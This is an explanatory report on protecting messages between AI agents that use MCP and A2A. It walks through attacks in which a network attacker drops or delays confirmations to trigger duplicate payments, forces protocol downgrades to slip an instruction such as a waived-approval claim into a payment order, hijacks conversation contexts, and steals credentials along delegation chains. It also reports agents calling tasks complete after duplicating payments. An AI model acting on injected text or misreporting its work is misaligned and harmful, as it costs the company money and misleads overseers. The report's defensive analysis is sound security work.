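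Checking doesn't help if the first request is still on its way. The agent looks for the payment, finds nothing and sends another request, and then both arrive. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of these runs. Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. When the network delivered a single request twice, which has the same effect as a replay attack, the duplication rate was 74 per cent.

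Changing the services worked better than relying on the model. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it when it retried. The agents' reports were also unreliable, since they described the task as complete in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

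### How an attacker could exploit a lost reply

A faulty connection can lead a hasty agent to repeat a proposal and pay a supplier twice, without any attack. But an attacker, such as a dishonest supplier, can cause the fault deliberately.

Suppose the supplier's accomplice controls a device on the network path between the purchasing agent and the payments agent. Even if TLS protects the connection, the accomplice can let the order through and drop the confirmation. After a timeout, the purchasing agent writes a second order with a new nonce and a valid signature, and the payments agent pays again, although the accomplice has not forged or copied anything. Xu and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who causes lost acknowledgements, but they measured how agents respond to uncertain outcomes, not how often such an attacker would succeed on a real network.

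Li's results suggest that delaying the order would work better against a strong model than dropping the confirmation. The accomplice would hold the first order until the purchasing agent had looked for the payment, found none and sent another order, and would then let both orders through. Because the traffic is encrypted, the accomplice would have to guess which message to hold from its timing and size. Li simulated the delays without an attacker.

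Comparing the two agents' logs can reveal an ordinary replay but not either of these methods, because both logs contain the same two signed orders. The payments agent can catch the duplicate by checking whether the company has already paid for order 881. If the purchasing agent has opened a new order for the same goods, that check also fails, and the payments agent needs a record tied to the manager's original approval.

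## How does a forced downgrade let hidden commands in?

Two agents have to agree on a protocol version before they can use its protections. An attacker who interferes with that agreement can leave both on a version without encryption or signatures, and then add text to their messages.

Suppose the company's purchasing and payments agents both support two versions of an in-house protocol. Version 2 encrypts and signs every message. Version 1 does neither, and the company keeps it only for a supplier with an old system. The purchasing agent first offers versions 2 and 1. This offer is unprotected because the agents haven't yet agreed how to protect their messages. An attacker on the network path deletes version 2 from the offer and forwards the rest. The payments agent always picks the newest version on offer, which is now version 1. The purchasing agent receives that answer and treats the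 payments agent as an old system that supports only version 1.

The order for €12,000 then crosses the network as plain text. The attacker leaves the supplier, amount and order number unchanged and adds a sentence saying that a manager has waived approval for this supplier's future invoices. The payments agent's model reads the whole message, but the company's staff see only the three correct values on their screen. Under version 2, the added sentence would have made the signature invalid, and the payments agent's software would have rejected the order before the model read it.

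### Signing the negotiation

The usual repair is for the agents to compare what each of them saw. After the attack, their records of the negotiation differ.

| | Purchasing agent's record | Payments agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Versions offered | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| Version chosen | 1 | 1 |

Each agent computes a hash of its record, a short value that changes if any part of the record changes. It signs the hash with its private key and sends the signed hash to the other agent. The purchasing agent computes H(2, 1; 1) and the payments agent computes H(1; 1). The hashes don't match, so both agents stop before anyone sends an order. The attacker can't substitute a matching hash without one of the private keys.

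The record also needs a new random value from each agent. Without one, the attacker could replay a signed hash from before the payments agent's upgrade, when it really did answer the same offer with version 1.

This repair fails if version 1 is older than the check. A genuine version 1 agent doesn't send a signed hash, so the purchasing agent can't require one and still deal with the old supplier. The attacker deletes the payments agent's hash along with the 2, and the purchasing agent receives exactly what an old system would send. Improving version 2 can't solve this, because the agents never run it. The purchasing agent has to know from another source, such as its own settings, that the payments agent supports version 2.

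Retries cause a different failure. Suppose the purchasing agent first offers only version 2, and the attacker breaks the connection. If the purchasing agent then retries with only version 1, both agents record that version 1 was offered and chosen. Their hashes match because the attacker disrupted only the first negotiation and did not alter the second.

### What web encryption went through first

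Browsers and websites had all of these problems. In 2009, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released sslstrip, a tool that exploited people's habit of typing web addresses without "https". The browser first requested the unencrypted page, and the site redirected it to the encrypted one. sslstrip intercepted the redirect, opened its own encrypted connection to the site and served the pages to the visitor unencrypted. The browser never started a secure connection, so it had no negotiation to check and showed no warning.

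POODLE, an attack that Google researchers published in 2014, exploited browsers' retries. Some old servers failed when a browser offered them a recent version of TLS, so browsers tried again with older versions. An attacker could keep breaking the connection until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996, and then use a flaw in it to recover login cookies piece by piece. SSL 3.0 did check that both sides had the same record of the negotiation, but this didn't reveal the attack because each retry was a separate, untampered negotiation. As a first defence, engineers had browsers add a marker to each retry. If the server supported a newer version than the marked retry offered, it refused the connection.

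In the Logjam attack of 2015, an attacker changed the browser's request so that the server used deliberately weakened keys, a leftover from American export rules of the 1990s. The two sides still compared their records of the negotiation at the end, but this check was too weak because it relied on keys derived from the weakened exchange. After a week of preparation for one commonly used set of numbers, the Logjam researchers could break a connection in about a minute and then forge the final check. That set left about 7 per cent of the million most popular HTTPS sites open to the attack.

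TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed the weakened keys and many other old options. The server now signs a record of the negotiation with the private key behind its certificate, so breaking a weak key exchange is no longer enough to hide tampering with it. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates an older version, it also puts a fixed marker in its random value, and a TLS 1.3 client that finds the marker ends the connection. None of this helps against sslstrip, which prevents TLS from starting. Websites counter it by telling browsers to use only encrypted connections for a set period.

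Agents use the same TLS software as other programs, so they get these fixes too, as long as they connect to an "https" address and check the certificate. But agents also negotiate settings over that connection, such as the MCP or A2A version, the login method and the message format. TLS protects those choices on the network path, but not inside a gateway that decrypts the traffic.

### Four protections an attacker can remove

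| Downgrade | What the attacker changes | What the attacker can do next | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From encrypted to plaintext transport | The address or redirect that the client follows | Read and alter every message | The client refuses unencrypted addresses |
| From a new to an old protocol version | The list of versions, or an error reply | Exploit flaws that the new version fixed | Each agent sets a minimum version |
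| From required to optional login or signing | The stated requirements, or the signature itself | Forge messages | The receiver rejects anything unsigned |
| From typed fields to free text | The list of accepted formats | Add an instruction to a correct order | The receiver accepts only fixed fields |

An attacker may need more than one of these downgrades. If the agents fall back to an older protocol version but keep TLS, someone on the network path still can't add a sentence to the order. If they lose TLS but the payments agent still requires a valid signature, the attacker can read the order but not change it.

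The effect of weakening a requirement depends on which agent enforces it. An attacker who deletes the login requirement from the payments agent's Agent Card may get the purchasing agent to send an order without a token. The payments agent will still refuse the order if its own software requires a token. The requirement disappears only if the payments agent also takes its rules from something the attacker can edit.

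Attackers can target optional security features too. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), when only one side supports an extension to MCP, that side must either return to the core protocol or reject the request. A company that added message signing as an extension would have to choose rejection. Otherwise, an attacker who could edit the list of extensions could turn signing off by deleting its name. A2A lets an agent mark an extension as required. Under the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, such an agent must return an error if the client doesn't declare support, so deleting the name from the client's request stops the exchange instead of letting it continue without the extension.

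Only programs that can read prose can be downgraded from typed fields to free text. An A2A message can carry text, a file, a link or structured data, and the client may list the formats it accepts in reply. An attacker inside a gateway could delete the structured format from that list and leave only text. The answering agent would then write an honest reply in sentences, where an added sentence would look normal. A free-text "remarks" field has the same weakness, even if every other field is typed.

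### How MCP and A2A choose a version

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no opening handshake. The client states a version in every request, and a server that doesn't support that version returns an error listing the ones it does. The client should then choose a version they share and try again. That list is equivalent to the offer in the example above, so an attacker who can rewrite the server's reply can delete the new version from it. In the MCP project's PHP toolkit, a client that receives a list of only older versions falls back to the handshake those versions use.

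A client that supports old and new versions will also fall back to an old one if the server answers its first modern request with an error the client doesn't recognise, because the rules treat any such answer as a sign of an old server. To exploit this, an attacker would replace the server's reply with a plain "bad request" error.

The Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, a guide to the project's TypeScript toolkit, describes safeguards that would have stopped the method used in POODLE. If a remote server doesn't answer, refuses a login or has a fault, the client reports a failure and does not try the old handshake. An attacker who can only drop encrypted traffic therefore can't make an ordinary client fall back. Clients that run in a web browser are a possible exception. They fall back when the browser blocks the first request under its rules for contacting other sites, and browsers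 tend to report a broken connection in much the same way.

The rule is different for servers that run on the client's own machine. If such a server doesn't respond, the client falls back to the old handshake. An attacker who could stop the server from responding would already have access to the machine.

A successful downgrade could also outlast the attack. MCP advises clients to remember whether a server is old or new, and lets them keep that record across restarts. The TypeScript guide warns that a record that wrongly lists a new server as old "succeeds silently", because the server will usually still accept the old handshake. A client that recorded the payments agent's server as old during a few minutes of tampering could keep using the old version for months. Recording the server as new gives some protection, because the client will then notice a failure. But the rules let the client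 test the server again after a failure, and the attacker could interfere with that test too.

In A2A, an agent publishes its connection options in advance in an Agent Card, which lists the addresses where it accepts requests and the protocol version for each. The client takes the first entry it can use, then states its version in a header, a labelled line at the top of each request. Under the specification, agents treat a missing header as version 0.3, the release before 1.0. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, includes a sample card from the project's Python toolkit that offers three ways to connect, each in both 1.0 and 0.3.

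Deleting the header probably wouldn't work as a downgrade on its own. Version 1.0 renamed the operations and changed the structure of messages, so software that reads a 1.0 request as 0.3 usually can't process it. The attacker would also have to translate the request into 0.3, and someone who can do that can already rewrite the payment order without a downgrade.

The same difficulty applies to most downgrades between versions of either protocol. A downgrade helps an attacker only when the new version has a protection that the old one lacks. The TypeScript guide's comparison of old and new MCP has no row for encryption or message signing, and an A2A 1.0 message has no signature field. Falling back therefore doesn't turn a protected order into plain text the way it does in the in-house protocol.

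A forced downgrade can still bring back old faults. Older versions of MCP allow a server to keep a session for each client, and a client may fall back as far as a web transport that the project has since deprecated. JFrog found a flaw in software that used sessions over that kind of transport, which let an attacker guess another client's session number. The current TypeScript toolkit reduces the risk by answering old clients without sessions by default, but a server built with other software might not.

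An attacker can do more with Agent Cards. If a card is unsigned, the client cannot detect whether an attacker has deleted the 1.0 entries, removed the login requirements or changed an address from "https" to "http", though a client that follows the specification should reject an unencrypted address in production. A signature would expose all these changes, and A2A's toolkits include software to check one, as Ghumare explains in the guide's second part. But signatures are optional, and if the client accepts unsigned cards from older agents, the attacker can delete the signature and then edit the card.

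An attacker might also replay an old card. The specification lists no expiry date among the card's fields, so a genuine card from before the payments agent's upgrade could still carry a valid signature while offering only version 0.3. The client could catch this only if it had stored the newer card or if the payments agent had changed its signing key when it upgraded.

### Documented practice or inference?

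OWASP includes forced downgrades in ASI07. In PointGuard AI's summary, an attacker forces agents into a legacy mode and then injects objectives or risk parameters. For the company's payments agent, that could mean raising the amount it may send without approval. The worked example combines this attack with a separate entry in the summary, in which an attacker adds hidden instructions to messages on an unencrypted channel.

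The most detailed analysis of agent protocols, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), compares MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents agree on a format by exchanging documents that describe it, and ANP gives each agent a cryptographic identity that doesn't depend on a central registry. One of the twelve weaknesses the paper assesses is a lack of protection against downgrades to an older protocol version.

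| Protocol | What Anbiaee and colleagues found | Harm they expect |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Nothing ties users to a particular version, and signing is not mandatory | Flaws that developers had fixed return |
| A2A | The protocol stays compatible with older versions | Old errors return in the affected agent, and login limits the spread |
| Agora | Agents may accept outdated format documents | Agents communicate insecurely, which undermines trust across the network |
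| ANP | Agents receive version hints but may ignore them | Security degrades within an organisation |

Anbiaee and colleagues rated the likelihood and impact of each weakness from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two, counting a score of 6 or 9 as high risk. They rated MCP and Agora high risk for updates and maintenance as a whole, and ANP relatively safer. They based the ratings on design documents and expert judgement, not incidents, because the protocols were new and had few public deployments. Their one experiment was on a different problem, in which a client runs a malicious tool that has the same name as a genuine one.

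Much of the paper's MCP finding concerns people installing an old server program with known flaws, which is dangerous but isn't a forced downgrade. It doesn't require an attacker between two agents, and signing the negotiation wouldn't prevent it. Some of the paper's details are also doubtful. It credits "MCP v1.2" with adding login tokens, although the Model Context Protocol identifies its versions by date, and it describes Agent Cards as unsigned when A2A already allowed signatures. The paper appeared in February 2026, before A2A 1.0 and the July revision of MCP. It is more useful for finding places to look for problems than for measuring risk.

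The risk of forced downgrades between AI agents is therefore inferred from older attacks and protocol documents rather than documented in practice. Neither OWASP's scenario nor the four-protocol comparison cites a working attack of this kind or a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The inference is strong for an in-house system like the company's, where the old version lacks encryption and the agents choose it automatically. It is weaker for MCP and A2A, because an attacker who can alter the choice of version can usually alter the messages too.

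Attackers don't need to downgrade a server that requires no login, and Zhou and colleagues found that many public MCP servers don't require one. A successful downgrade would be hard to notice, though, because messages still arrive and neither agent reports an error. A company that doesn't record which protocol version its agents used would have little reason to investigate.

### Should agents refuse old versions?

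The surest defence is to allow no fallback to a weaker version. The TypeScript toolkit lets a developer pin a client to the July 2026 version of MCP, so that the client refuses to connect to a server that doesn't offer that version. A server can also be set to reject old clients. By default, though, a client uses the old handshake without checking for anything newer, and a server answers it. Two up-to-date programs can therefore use the old version even when there is no attacker.

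The toolkit's developers had practical reasons for this. Some local servers shut down when they receive a request they don't recognise, and others never answer, which leaves the user waiting. Refusing old versions also cuts off legitimate partners. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, warns that a 0.3 client immediately fails to read a 1.0 Agent Card. The A2A project finished the 1.0 specification on 12 March 2026, but its JavaScript toolkit didn't fully support it until 22 July, according to Ghumare. A company that refused version 0.3 in March could have lost contact for four months with every partner that relied on that toolkit.

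The A2A specification advises clients that need the latest features to request a specific version and "avoid automatic fallback to older versions", because they might silently lose functionality. Security is a stronger reason, since a client keeps working after it loses a signature check, which makes the loss harder to notice than a missing feature that may cause a visible failure.

The two sides of this dispute disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. A weather agent that answers strangers can reasonably accept old versions because a false forecast does little harm, but a payments agent should refuse them. If one supplier can't upgrade yet, the company can record that supplier as an exception, with an end date and a low payment limit. An attacker who deletes version 2 from the purchasing agent's offer then gains nothing, because the exception doesn't apply to the purchasing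 agent.

Strict refusal lets an attacker easily stop payments, since any interference with the negotiation ends the connection, though an attacker in that position can block the traffic anyway. The greater danger is that staff who face repeated failures will re-enable fallback to get payments moving, which may be what the attacker wants.

### Old and new algorithms during the post-quantum transition

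The same problem is now arising in encryption. Much of today's cryptography relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The US standards body NIST has published standards for post-quantum algorithms, which rely on different problems. Most systems have to offer both kinds of algorithm during the changeover.

That changeover became more urgent in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, through tests of unreleased models, each had found flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they exist in every correct implementation. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and will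 move critical systems sooner.

The statement names no algorithms. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and gave cautious advice about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", according to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). RSA and elliptic curves are the two main families of older public-key methods. His advice is a reasonable basis for planning, but it does not show what the laboratories found. Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other companies signed, extended that call to organisations in general.

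Suppose the purchasing agent's TLS software offers two ways to agree on keys, one that uses elliptic curves alone and one that adds a post-quantum algorithm. If an attacker deletes the second from the offer, the payments agent's server will choose the first. TLS 1.3 detects the deletion because the server signs its record of the negotiation. But many servers still sign with RSA or an elliptic curve. If an attacker could forge those signatures, the check would fail for much the same reason as in Logjam.

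An attacker with that ability wouldn't need to tamper with the list. They could pose as the payments agent's server and sign with the old algorithm. Giving the genuine server a post-quantum certificate would not stop this, because the impostor chooses which kind of certificate to present. The purchasing agent is safe from the impostor only once it refuses certificates that use the old algorithm.

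Stored traffic is easier to protect. If both agents use the new key exchange today, a recording of their traffic stays secret even if someone breaks elliptic curves next year. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A payment order may have little value by the time they decrypt it, but an API key that never expires could still work.

Signed messages and Agent Cards need the same treatment as certificates. Ghumare's example card is signed with an elliptic-curve signature. A card can carry several signatures, so an agent could add a post-quantum one and keep the old one for clients that can't read it. But if a client accepts either signature, an attacker who can forge the old one can edit the card, sign it again and leave out the new one. To prevent this, the client has to require the post-quantum signature from any agent it knows to have upgraded.

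The NSA also wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding a system, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Agility makes it easier to respond when an algorithm fails, but a system that can switch algorithms usually has to negotiate which one to use. Operators therefore need to be able to remove an algorithm from every agent that still accepts it as quickly as they can add one.

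## What do MCP and A2A require, and what do they leave open?

Two agents can follow every mandatory rule of MCP or A2A and still lack some protection against interception, forgery or replay, because both standards leave many controls optional. Capitalised keywords show how binding each rule is. Software has to follow every MUST rule to conform to the standard. Developers can set aside a SHOULD rule if they have a good reason, and MAY rules are optional. In the table, "required" means MUST and "recommended" means SHOULD.

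| Protection | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 of 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Required for the server that issues login tokens | Required in production; TLS 1.3 and certificate checks recommended |
| Login | Optional; recommended for remote servers | Required as far as the Agent Card lists a login method |
| Tokens, where login is in use | Server must refuse tokens meant for another service; short lifetimes recommended | Agent chooses the method, such as API keys, OAuth or mutual TLS |
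| Message signing | No rule | No signature field |
| Replay | Expiry recommended, for saved request state only | No compulsory check |
| Agent Card signing | MCP has no Agent Cards | Optional since version 0.3 |

### Encryption and login

A2A has the stricter rule on encryption. According to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0, agents in production must use HTTPS. But the standard only recommends that clients check the server's certificate, even though the protection depends on that check.

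MCP's encryption rules are less direct. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires HTTPS for the login server, which issues tokens, and requires developers to follow the OAuth 2.1 draft's rules on protecting tokens in transit. A tool server without login has no tokens to protect, and the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers remote servers, doesn't separately require such a server to encrypt its traffic.

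The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes login optional, although remote servers should authenticate every connection. An A2A server must check every request against the login methods listed in its own Agent Card, so it has nothing to check if the card lists none.

If an MCP server uses login, the client must send its token with every request, and the server must refuse a token issued for another service. If the company's payments server accepted the purchasing agent's token for a price-comparison tool, whoever runs that tool could use the token to order payments. An MCP server also must not pass a client's token on to another service. These are still bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it at the server it was issued for until it expires.

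### Signatures

Neither protocol defines a signature on individual messages, so a gateway that decrypts a payment order can change it. MCP clients copy the name of the tool they are calling into a header, so that gateways can apply rules without reading the whole message. An attacker could label a request as a price lookup to get it past the gateway and put a payment order in the body, so MCP servers must reject any request whose header and body don't match. An attacker who controls the gateway can get around this check by changing both.

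A2A allows agents to sign their Agent Cards. According to the documentation of AG2, an agent framework, TLS protects a card only in transit, but a signature stays with the card when a client stores it or a registry passes it on. To sign a card, the agent puts the card's fields in a standard order and signs the result. The client puts the fields in the same order and checks the signature with the agent's public key.

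The signature can include the web address of the key needed to verify it, according to a guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts MCP. An attacker can write a false card, sign it with their own key and give that key's address, so the client has to decide separately whose keys to trust. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, adds that a valid signature doesn't prove that an agent is safe or reliable.

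### What the replay rules cover

The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out a defence against replay for one situation. Suppose the payments agent asks a bank's MCP server to send €12,000, and the server needs a manager's confirmation first. The server replies with a question and a block of saved state that records the pending transfer. It can then discard the request. The payments agent gets the manager's answer and resends the original request with the answer and the saved state. Any copy of the bank's server can complete the transfer, because the second message contains everything it needs.

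A malicious client could change the saved state before returning it. If the state affects permissions or business decisions, the server must protect its integrity and reject it if the integrity check fails. To limit replay, the server should also include the client's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the protected state. This prevents another client from using the state and stops anyone from attaching it to a different payment. The same client could still send the confirmed payment twice before the state expires, so a server that needs single use has to keep its own record of used states.

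One of the new rules makes duplicates of ordinary requests harder to spot. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to resend the request under a new request number, so the server can't use that number to recognise the repeat. An attacker who drops the bank's confirmation could therefore cause a second payment while both programs follow the rules. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. The bank has to supply its own way to recognise a repeated payment.

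A2A doesn't require receivers to check for replays either, so the plain A2A receiver in Ghosh's test caught none. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) lists Timestamp among four official example extensions for version 1.0.1, released in May 2026, but a timestamp alone doesn't stop a replay.

### How MCP's login rules changed

MCP's first version, from November 2024, had no standard login. The revision of 26 March 2025 added one based on OAuth. That revision let a tool server issue its own tokens as well as accept them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A client found the login address by dropping everything after the domain name in the tool server's address.

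The Model Context Protocol's revision of 18 June 2025 separated issuing tokens from checking them. The tool server now only checked tokens, and clients had to state which server they wanted a token for. By November 2025, the protocol also required a tool server with login to publish a document naming its login servers, so clients no longer had to work out the address.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes MCP's July 2026 revision as a security-hardening pass that drew on earlier failures. One addition is for clients that use several login servers. An attacker who runs one of these servers can try to confuse the client about which server has replied, so that the client sends the attacker a login code from an honest server. Login servers should now put their name in the reply, and the client must compare any name it receives with the one it expected. If a server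 neither sends its name nor advertises that it does, the client continues without the check. The project expects to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

The largest change in July was the removal of sessions. Before that, operators had to send each client back to the same copy of a server or give all the copies a shared store (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Now each request contains what the server needs, so any copy can answer it.

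This also removes the session numbers that made the JFrog attack possible. But a server that must keep information between calls now issues its own identifier, which the client sends back as ordinary tool input. If the server doesn't check which client an identifier belongs to, the same weakness returns. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, warns that developers who remove session checks without checking the credentials on every request create a security gap.

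### Why older servers lag

Server owners have little immediate reason to upgrade. The July revision breaks compatibility, so upgrading takes work, and an old server usually keeps working because clients built with the TypeScript toolkit use the old handshake by default. Features the project marks for removal also stay in the specification for at least twelve months. The original web transport is still there, although its replacement was introduced in March 2025.

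Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP toolkits at more than 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. This figure is a rough guide to how much software depends on the protocol, not a count of servers, because it includes automatic rebuilds of the same program.

Login was optional under the November 2025 MCP rules and still is, so upgrading wouldn't necessarily make an open server require it. Hyrax cites a survey by Astrix Security in which 8.5 per cent of MCP servers used OAuth, and wrongly concludes that most deployments already broke those rules.

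### Eleven weaknesses in A2A

In *A2ABreak*, published in September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues examined what an attacker could do while obeying every rule of A2A 1.0. They assumed that all parties also followed the recommendations and turned on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards, so they attribute a successful attack to the specification, not to a developer's omission.

The researchers used Claude models to turn the specification into 929 short statements and check each one against the original text. Of these, 283 described how an exchange moves from one state to another, for example from "submitted" to "working". They combined these statements into a map with 37 states and 76 transitions. A model then searched the map for sequences of permitted steps that defeated one of the protocol's own security goals. A complete run cost about $41.

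Five searches produced 17 candidates, and an automated check passed 16 of them. Three of the researchers reviewed those 16 by hand, accepting 11, finding one duplicate and rejecting four because existing rules prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3 per cent. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6 per cent, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found. At that precision, the F1 score is correct only if the search found every real weakness, and nobody knows how many it missed.

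The map made a difference. Given only the specification, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks, and all nine failed the same check. The main limitation is that the people who built the system also judged its findings, spending about 15 minutes or less on each. The evidence is stronger for three of the 11 findings. The researchers wrote separate formal models for these, and automatic checkers found the attack in each model but not after the proposed repair was added.

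### A conversation without an owner

One of those three attacks uses context identifiers, which let A2A agents continue a conversation over several tasks. Suppose the payments agent and the purchasing agent have an open conversation that includes supplier details and a manager's recent approvals. An attacker controls the agent that compiles the weekly spending report. That agent has its own valid login, and the attacker has found the conversation's identifier in a log.

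The reporting agent sends the payments agent a message with that identifier but no task number. The payments agent checks only that the context and the task match, so a message without a task number passes. It then starts a new task inside the purchasing agent's conversation. Its model's input includes the earlier messages, so the reply may reveal which suppliers are approved. The attacker's message also stays in the conversation and will be part of the model's input when it handles the purchasing agent's next order.

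TLS and login checks don't prevent this, because the attacker uses an encrypted connection and a genuine account. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for contexts. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who owns each context and deny access to anyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it.

### Identity lost along a chain

Another of the three attacks arises when agents delegate a task. Suppose a manager gives a task to the planning agent, which delegates it to a supplier-search agent that an attacker controls. The search agent then delegates part of the work to a shipping agent.

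1. The planning agent logs in to the search agent under its own name. Nothing in the protocol passes on the manager's identity.
2. The shipping agent needs access to a customs service, so it replies to the search agent that it requires authorisation.
3. The search agent passes that reply back to the planning agent. The reply doesn't identify the agent that needs access.
4. The planning agent asks the manager, who sees a request that appears to come from the planning agent itself.
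5. The manager gets a credential from the customs service, which knows nothing about the chain either, and sends it back through the agents.
6. The search agent keeps a copy before passing the credential on, and uses it later for its own purposes.

A2A has a rule for protecting credentials, but an agent can't apply it properly without knowing which agent the credential is for. The proposed fix is a signed record of the original requester and every agent in the chain. The credential should also work at only one service and only with the intended agent's key.

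This is the closest of the 11 findings to replay, although the attacker reuses a credential rather than a message. Lotfi and colleagues classify the lost identity as spoofing, along with two weaknesses in Agent Cards. One is the question of whose signing keys to trust, and the other is that an agent can advertise skills it doesn't have, even on a signed card. Several of the remaining weaknesses have little to do with false identity, such as updates that continue after a client has lost access and tasks that can wait forever.

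Lotfi and colleagues didn't examine transport security, which they assumed was working, or test any running agents. Their study therefore can't show how often A2A traffic crosses a network unencrypted, or how many developers already check who owns a context without being required to. They reported the context and identity weaknesses to A2A's maintainers at the Linux Foundation and proposed fixes. The project's steering committee is working with the researchers on changes to the specification.

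### Five protocols against eleven principles

In *AgentRFC* (March 2026), Zheng and Zhang compared five protocols with 11 security principles of their own, such as that every agent must have a verifiable identity and that an agent may not delegate more authority than it has. The protocols were MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol and two that are both abbreviated as ACP, one for agents in general and one that connects coding agents to editors. Zheng and Zhang built a small model of each protocol that included an attacker, then used a program to check the possible sequences of events. The program found 33 violations among the 55 combinations of protocol and principle.

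Many of these failures violate principles that Zheng and Zhang consider necessary, rather than the protocol's own rules. A2A, for example, does not limit how much authority an agent may delegate or require agents to keep an audit log. By contrast, MCP's specification requires servers to remove harmful content from tool output, but the project's reference toolkit did nothing to enforce this.

Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on software from two of the protocols and report that the tests confirmed violations. They are withholding the details while developers respond, so outsiders can't yet judge how many tests failed or how serious the failures were. The work predates MCP's July revision, which removed sessions, so one of its criticisms, that the protocol doesn't cancel credentials when a session closes, no longer applies in that form.

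Combining protocols can create security risks. Suppose a program receives tool results over MCP and turns them into tasks for other agents over A2A. A malicious instruction in a supplier's record could pass through this program and lead an agent to delegate more authority than anyone had granted it. Zheng and Zhang modelled five such combinations and checked 21 conditions, of which 20 failed. Chains of tool servers, in which one server passes requests to the next, failed every condition.

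The 20 failures are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the models contain only two or three agents and the researchers wrote both the bridge and the conditions it had to meet. A bridge without safeguards is likely to fail most of those conditions. The useful finding is that none of the protocols sets security rules for bridges, so each developer has to invent their own.

### Faults of deployment and faults of design

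Zheng and Zhang divide an agent protocol into six layers, from transport security to audit. Transport security is the only layer they rate as complete in every protocol, because all of them can rely on TLS. The rating applies to the protocols' designs, and TrendAI counted deployed servers that don't use encryption.

An attacker who reads or changes unencrypted traffic between two agents is therefore mostly exploiting the system's configuration. The operator can turn on TLS without waiting for a new version of either protocol. MCP's designers share some of the responsibility, because a server that requires no login and uses an unencrypted connection goes against their recommendations but may not break any mandatory rule on transport or login. Configuration alone does not fix the weaknesses in identity and delegation. A company could configure the latest A2A software perfectly and still have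 no standard way to learn who first requested a payment.

The designers have good reasons for making some controls optional. A local MCP server that only its owner's program can reach doesn't need a web login, and a public weather service may have nothing to protect. The Model Context Protocol documentation strongly recommends login where a server handles a user's own data or where its operator needs to know who did what. Most of the open servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample were harmless, which gives some support to leaving login optional elsewhere. A2A's designers keep identity out of the message so that companies can use their existing web login systems. Stricter rules would also cut off partners with older systems.

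These arguments work for login, which one operator can require of every client, but not for identity along a chain of agents. However careful its own operator is, the payments agent can't verify who started a request if the agents before it didn't pass that information on. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that this kind of protection must be part of the protocol, because it works only if every agent in the chain takes part.

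## How can messages between agents be protected, and how is the protection tested?

A company that runs both the purchasing agent and the payments agent can add most of the missing protection itself with existing standards, without waiting for MCP or A2A to change. Each layer of protection depends on the agents having separate identities and keys, so setting those up is the first step.

### An identity and a key for every agent

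SPIFFE, an open standard for naming running programs, gives each program an identifier that looks like a web address, such as spiffe://company.example/purchasing. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, checks where a program is running before issuing a certificate that ties the program's identifier to a key.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It requires every agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that expires, preferably after a short time. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could make it disclose them. The software around the model holds the private key and does the signing.

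With separate keys, a compromised reporting program can no longer pass as the purchasing agent, as long as the payments agent checks the sender's identity. This requires a service that issues and renews certificates. An attacker who takes over that service can impersonate every agent, and if the service is down for longer than the certificates last, the agents can't connect to each other.

### Secure connections and a closed message bus

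The two agents can use these certificates for mutual TLS. An attacker on the network path then can't read or change an order, and a stranger who finds the payments agent's address can't log in. Where a gateway or load balancer decrypts the traffic, Kasselman and colleagues consider proof of identity inside the message more robust.

On a message bus, the broker should let only the purchasing agent publish to the payments topic and only the payments agent read from it. This shuts out the reporting program, but not the people who run the broker. Someone has to update the permissions whenever an agent takes on a new role.

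### Protection that survives gateways

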